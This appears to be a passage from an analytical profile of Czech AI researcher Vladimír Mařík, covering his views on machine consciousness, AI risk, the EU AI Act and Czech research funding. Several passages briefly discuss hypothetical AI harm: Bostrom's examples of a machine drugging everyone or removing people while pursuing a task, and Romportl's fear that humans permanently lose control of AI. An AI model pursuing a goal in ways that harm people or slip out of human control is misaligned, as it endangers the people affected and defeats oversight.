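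His current view on consciousness is clearest in an undated remark in *When should we start to worry about AI?*, published by CertiCon, the company he founded. He said that AI systems "will not have consciousness anytime soon", but would imitate it very plausibly. The first half repeats what he told Bendová. The emphasis on plausible imitation is new, because in 2018 he had talked about a seal with a few set movements and a voice on tape.

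The concession is also bigger than it looks, because his own 2018 definition of AI is what we can't tell apart from a human. By that definition, a machine that plausibly imitates consciousness would be AI in the full sense. It would also make two of his old worries worse. Lonely people would find it easier to settle for a machine that seems to care about them, and a machine that seems sincere would be better at changing their minds.

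He gave other long interviews in these years. CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík's big interview for Radio Universum* reports that Martina Kociánová interviewed him in three parts, apparently in the summer of 2024, about public attitudes to AI, ethics and law, future technology, social and political effects, and regulation. The web portal Seznam's headline for its interview was about what to "(not) be afraid of", according to CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in interview for Seznam.cz*. Both notices list the subjects but not his answers, so it's unclear from them whether he has changed his mind about weapons or about humanity's ability to stop. Seznam's headline fits his views better than the title of his book does, because he has always listed some things to fear.

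### Can a machine without feelings be dangerous?

Mařík declared in 2018 that no machine had ever shown an emotion. Even if that is still true, the harm done by the dangers he describes, the general's robot, ransomware and fake news, doesn't depend on machines having emotions. Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who is much more pessimistic than Mařík, said in Daily Philosophy's *Roman Yampolskiy on the dangers of AI* that a system can be very good at solving problems without being conscious.

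A defender of Mařík could answer that consciousness matters for motives. People seize power out of fear, greed or pride, and a machine that feels nothing has no reason to turn against anyone. Černý and Wiedermann made a similar argument about GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. They said that such a network understands nothing, wants nothing and can't suddenly decide to rob bank accounts to pay for an army of machines.

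They also set out Bostrom's reply that a machine can do harm just by carrying out a task. If people tell it to make everyone happy, it might drug them all. If they tell it to stop climate change, it might get rid of people because they cause the pollution. In the same way, someone who builds a dam usually doesn't move the anthill there, despite having nothing against the ants.

Černý and Wiedermann found these stories hard to believe because the machine in them is stupid rather than evil. It is supposed to be superintelligent and well read, yet it doesn't realise that drugging everyone is a bad idea. Their objection has grown stronger as language models have become better at working out what people mean by a vague request. But a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a good fraudster understands his victims.

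Their best argument is that nobody knows the way from present-day AI to superintelligence, though pessimists write as if they did. They compared worrying about superintelligence in 2023 to worrying that colonies on Mars will want independence. Černý's chapter in the 2024 book has "terra incognita" in its title and seems to develop the same idea. The objection works well against anyone who is sure that disaster is coming, but not against someone who gives a probability, as the philosopher Toby Ord did when he put the risk at one in ten, because giving a probability already admits ignorance. It also counts against Mařík's own view that superintelligence is several centuries away.

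### "Only programmed"

Mařík most often answered Bendová that a machine does only what someone has programmed it to do. This is true of the seal, but not of a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots. Programmers choose the examples, the goal and a procedure for learning. The network makes a guess, and the procedure measures the error and slightly adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, repeating this until the guesses are good. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up with, and engineers can read only a small part of them. Even Černý and Wiedermann, who call these systems mere programs, say that the networks apply rules they have *discovered* under human supervision.

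This was already true in 2018. The year before, the British company DeepMind had presented AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and learned to play better than any human by playing against itself.

Mařík could fairly reply that people still choose the goal and the data, and so remain responsible for the result. But people can be responsible for a system without being able to control it. His colleagues at Rockwell had written every rule for the simulated destroyer's cooling system by hand, and in the first tests the agents still couldn't find a route for the water.

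The claim that machines are one-sided has held up worst. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Český rozhlas' *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026) reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused the company of building on his work without acknowledging it. Two months later, Pěchouček told Český rozhlas that CTU still has to teach students what an algorithm is and how much memory it needs, but that people no longer write the program by hand. He also expected AI to help check assignments that another AI had written, which he found a little dystopian.

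General models now do research mathematics, programming and marking, which are very different jobs. Mařík can still say that such a model isn't a complete being with real emotions. But the argument that machines couldn't compete with us depended far more on their being narrow than on their lacking emotions.

### Romportl and Pěchouček

Mařík says AI is a tool. Jan Romportl, an AI researcher in the philosophy department of the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen, says we should use it *only* as our tool, because otherwise it can destroy us (*We'll never know if AI has consciousness, says Jan Romportl*, University of West Bohemia). Romportl also thinks we will never know whether an AI is conscious. If he is right, nobody can ever verify a promise that AI is safe because it has no consciousness.

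Romportl's main fear is that people will permanently lose control of AI. In Impuls' September 2026 interview *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni*, he mentioned people at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance of this happening within a decade at about 10%, and said that such predictions had been around for a long time. He also warned that totalitarian regimes, which have always suffered from their inability to innovate, might last permanently if AI innovates for them. This political danger goes further than anything Mařík described in 2018.

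Pěchouček is closer to Mařík. The new rector told Goldbergerová (2026) in May that he isn't afraid of AI taking over the world. He has plenty of other worries, and in July CTU (2026) listed some from another interview: upheaval in the labour market, increasingly sophisticated online fraud, and the ability of programs like ChatGPT to influence how people think. He said he had long warned that AI would one day be able to carry out a cyber attack, "and now it is happening".

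Pěchouček told Goldbergerová that the biggest danger is that people gradually lose the ability to make decisions for themselves. This is a problem for Mařík, who had told Bendová that it is up to each of us whether we let ourselves be controlled. His defence against manipulation depends on the ability that Pěchouček thinks people are losing.

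## What has he wanted from Czech and European AI policy?

Mařík has criticised Czech research policy for years, but he has also helped to make it. Around the start of 2020, TA ČR published his CV as a member of its research council, which designs the agency's grant programmes. HN's *Budoucnost strojírenství* (2024), a supplement to Hospodářské noviny that interviewed him at length, adds that he once headed that council. By 2022, according to the conference biography *Vladimir Marik*, he was also vice-chair of the government's Research, Development and Innovation Council, which advises ministers on science policy and drafts the state's research budget. He still held that post in March 2024.

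Both councils are advisory, so ministers can ignore them. The posts also gave him a conflict of interest, because CIIRC competes for money under the policies he was advising on. His position may have helped the institute, but TA ČR still dissolved the national centre for cybernetics and AI in 2023 despite his protests.

### National strategies

The Czech government adopted its first National AI Strategy in May 2019 and put the Ministry of Industry and Trade in charge. Its goals were to concentrate AI research, help companies adopt the technology, prepare workers for new jobs and adapt the law. A revised version from July 2024 runs to 2030 and covers research, education, the labour market, law and ethics, security, industry and public administration.

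Mařík's part in either version of the AI strategy is unclear. He led the team that wrote the Industry 4.0 plan, but neither TA ČR's CV nor the profile in HN connects him with the strategy. Officials may well have consulted him, given his posts, but that would not make him an author. He didn't sound like one in March 2024, four months before the revision, when he told HN that the country had no strategic vision. He said it could not turn its many partial national strategies into a real science policy, though he didn't single out the one on AI.

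He wanted the government to decide what the country should look like in ten years and to steer industry and research towards that. He gave the example of drones, which he said "we" had recommended around 2019 as a Czech specialisation because the country had excellent mechanical engineers, an aircraft industry and good programmers. The state did nothing, and Czech firms went on making screws for cars and parts for computers. He said that with better preparation, the country could have been a "drone superpower" two years before the interview.

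That would have been 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mařík did not say he meant military drones, but the date suggests it. In 2018 he had feared weapons that find and destroy the enemy by themselves. A drone with a human pilot avoids that problem, but armies have a strong reason to make drones more autonomous because the enemy can jam the pilot's radio link.

Mařík warned that AI and robots would need enormous amounts of electricity and that Czech planners had left this out of their calculations. He thought the government was wrong to bet on small modular nuclear reactors, and he wanted the country to join France and Finland in building a European fusion reactor. As evidence against small reactors, he said that the American firm NuScale had gone bankrupt developing them. NuScale had lost its first big project but stayed in business. In 2024 nobody had built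 a fusion reactor that could supply a power grid, so his alternative was many years from meeting the demand he was worried about.

### RICAIP

The Research and Innovation Centre on Advanced Industrial Production (RICAIP) comes closest to the policy Mařík wanted, in which several strong institutes share a large sum of money and work with industry. It grew out of an agreement that CIIRC signed with DFKI, the German research centre for AI, during German chancellor Angela Merkel's visit in 2016. Mařík told Czech Leaders that Merkel promised a million euros for shared equipment and that his German colleagues had the money within 14 days. More than a year later, he was still waiting for what Czech politicians had promised.

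The Germans bought 16 robots designed to work alongside people. Mařík's team wanted to use them in its own production lines, but transport cost too much, so the two institutes connected their machines over the internet. The engineers in Prague sent product designs to Germany, where colleagues printed the parts, and they watched on a screen as two robots there took part in the experiment. Mařík called this the first virtual testbed in Europe. A testbed is a small working production line where engineers try out machines and software before a factory relies on them.

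RICAIP opened in September 2019 to do the same on a larger scale. Besides CIIRC and DFKI, its partners are CEITEC, a research institute at Brno University of Technology, and ZeMA, a German centre for mechatronics and automation. Tilman Becker, then RICAIP's director, described its work in an interview in a newspaper supplement that opens with Kohoutová's *České firmy více analyzují svá data* (2021). His interviewer said the European Commission had given RICAIP nearly €50 million, or about CZK 1.2 billion. Becker said this was enough to get started, but that new projects and industry contracts would have to pay for the centre afterwards.

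The testbeds in Prague and Brno have robots that cooperate with people, and large machines that combine 3D printing with milling to make very different parts automatically. Companies can approach RICAIP directly, or its researchers find out what companies need through bodies such as the National Centre for Industry 4.0. A project may take a few weeks if the company already has the machine and only needs software, but a new production line takes several years.

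Karel Havlíček, the industry minister at the time, expected RICAIP to give significant support to small and medium-sized firms. But when the interviewer asked for names, Becker listed "really big players": Škoda Auto, Siemens, T-Mobile and Lego. He added that the centre was also open to smaller firms and supported companies founded by students and researchers, such as Pocket Virtuality and Factorio Solutions. He gave no figures for what any of these companies had gained. He thought that small firms sometimes failed to notice the market changing because they had succeeded with the same product for decades. If he is right, a testbed won't help those firms until somebody persuades them that they need one. Mařík's regret in 2025 that CIIRC does too little for Czech industry suggests that nobody had done this on a large scale.

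Mařík has taken over RICAIP from Becker, who was still running it in 2023. At the end of 2017, when the European project was only an idea, Mařík told Czech Leaders that he would be able to retire once he had laid its foundations.

In 2018 Mařík told Bendová that CIIRC was one of eight academic institutions chosen to cooperate on President Macron's plan to make France a leader in AI research. The institute also takes part in AI-MATTERS, which it presented in 2023 as a European infrastructure where technology companies can test AI in real-world conditions. These projects show that foreign partners take CIIRC seriously, but they are little evidence of what Mařík thinks the law should require of companies that test AI.

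### The AI Act

He has said little about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI. His Radio Universum interview that year dealt with regulation and certification, but the notice from CIIRC CTU lists only the topics. His most direct comment came in March 2024, when HN asked him what to do about deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings). He called them "extremely dangerous" and in effect illegal already, and wanted the law to treat them as a crime. He said that "law must step in" and that ethics would follow from it. He added that the AI Act was already an attempt to regulate the content of messages internationally, and that he hoped it would get final approval in April.

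He seems to support the Act mildly, but he misdescribed it. The Act requires people to label deepfakes so that viewers know they aren't real, as a summary by i-star.cz explains. It doesn't decide which messages people may publish or make deepfakes a crime. Under the text adopted in 2024, the labelling duty applies from August 2026. Labels are useful when advertisers or political parties use AI openly, but a fraudster who fakes a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother won't label the recording. For such cases, Mařík's demand for criminal law makes more sense than the Act does, although fraud is already a crime with or without AI. A ban on all deepfakes would also affect satire and film-making, and he didn't say which deepfakes he would ban.

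The Act does even less about autonomous weapons, the danger that frightened him most in 2018. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't limit how autonomously a weapon can act. Since February 2025, however, it has banned some AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm.

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but each country needs its own law to set up institutions and penalties, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Czech telecoms regulator (ČTÚ). ČTÚ's *AI Act v ČR*, a leaflet online in July 2026, describes the Czech law as a minimalist proposal with "absolutely no gold plating", meaning no national rules on top of the European ones. ČTÚ says it is aware that businesses and the public are strongly averse to new regulation.

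Tomáš Mikolov, the language-model pioneer who worked at CIIRC, shares that aversion. alphai.cz's *Tomáš Mikolov claims that AI regulation is created by people who know* (2024) reports his view that the people who write AI regulation know nothing about the technology, and adds that many critics of the Act have probably not read its key passages either. Mařík's remarks to HN were much more favourable to regulation than Mikolov's.

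But Mařík considered education more important than law. He wanted a public campaign to explain AI, and lessons about it from primary school onwards. He compared AI to a better screwdriver, with which a careless user can poke an eye out. He thought people should use common sense and decide for themselves what to believe. Yet he had just said that people were so swamped and dazed by the internet that they could not check whether news was trustworthy. If so, lessons in critical thinking will help only some of them, and probably not soon. Mařík did not argue for regulation on these grounds, but the rest would need someone else to check the news for them.

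### Money for the best

Mařík has spoken far more often about research funding. In 2018 he told Bendová that everything in the country was set up for "greyness". He said universities got money per head rather than for being outstanding, people with vision got no support, and talented young scientists left because they could not overcome the mass of narrow-minded people around them. Five years later he told CIIRC that the country lacked, above all, support for work that "goes beyond the grey".

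By 2024 he had more specific complaints about the education ministry, which had just distributed CZK 12.5 billion, mostly European money, in a programme for top research. Mařík said that it had done so without a single expert review, and that four ministry officials had then decided the appeals. One of his institute's proposals, a robotics project called Roboprox, won nearly half a billion crowns, but only after "enormous effort and lobbying", which he said should not be necessary. The ministry rejected Next-AI, a plan for a national AI centre prepared by about two dozen Czech experts. He also objected to a 2022 rule that large research facilities could get support only if the state had already funded them for eight to ten years. The rule shuts out new facilities, including CIIRC.

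By comparison, he said, the German government spent two billion euros a year on AI. He also said that none of the big Czech projects of the previous two years had AI research at its core. He warned that without quick action the country might as well disband the teams it had worked so hard to build.

His best-known example was Mikolov, who had worked at CIIRC for five years and won no Czech grants. Some reviewers had found his proposals too visionary for the country and others too mundane. Mařík suspected that nobody wanted Mikolov there because he set the bar too high for everyone else. Mařík also called him the father of ChatGPT, which is an exaggeration. Mikolov's work on representing words as lists of numbers was very influential, but ChatGPT is built on a different design that Google researchers published in 2017.

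Mikolov left CTU on 27 March 2025. On a conference panel about Czech AI that day, Mařík stressed the need to support science, according to *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, the moderator's report. Mikolov's departure fits Mařík's warning of a year earlier, but the report does not give Mikolov's reasons, and one departure does not show that talent is leaving in large numbers.

In 2021, by contrast, Becker, who was also at CIIRC, called the Czech government very open to investing in advanced technology. A new government took office that December, and some of Mařík's later complaints were about it. In 2023 he thanked ministers from three earlier governments for their support, and in 2024 he remarked that the current industry minister had not visited CIIRC in two years. But Mařík had already complained about greyness in 2018, so the change of government can't fully explain his complaints.

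There are good reasons not to give most of the money to an elite. Funding per student pays for teaching, and the talented young people whom Mařík calls a national treasure need that teaching before anyone can tell who they are. A small country that concentrates its funding on a few teams also loses more when it picks the wrong ones, and that risk is greater if officials choose as badly as Mařík says. He was also running one of the institutes that would benefit. The moderator of the 2025 panel asked more broadly whether a field can have too much money, and called it naive to think that more would solve everything.

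Mařík wants experts to judge proposals. This should mean fewer bad choices, although friendships and rivalries can bias experts too, especially in a country where everyone in a field knows everyone else. In 2018 he responded to the charge of elitism by saying that the top few percent determine the level of a nation, and that they must combine vision with responsibility towards society. He did not say who would hold them to it, but he doesn't trust academic senates to do so. In 2024 he complained that a bachelor's student had just become chair of the senate at a key technical university, and said the state should not let students decide the direction of institutions with budgets in the billions.

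The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence project now exists despite the rejection of Next-AI. According to CIIRC CTU's *Companies lack the courage to innovate*, it connects six academic institutions with more than thirty industrial partners and public bodies, and Mařík and Pěchouček both sit on its board. It spreads the work more widely than Mařík's talk of elites would suggest, though six institutions is still a fairly selective group.
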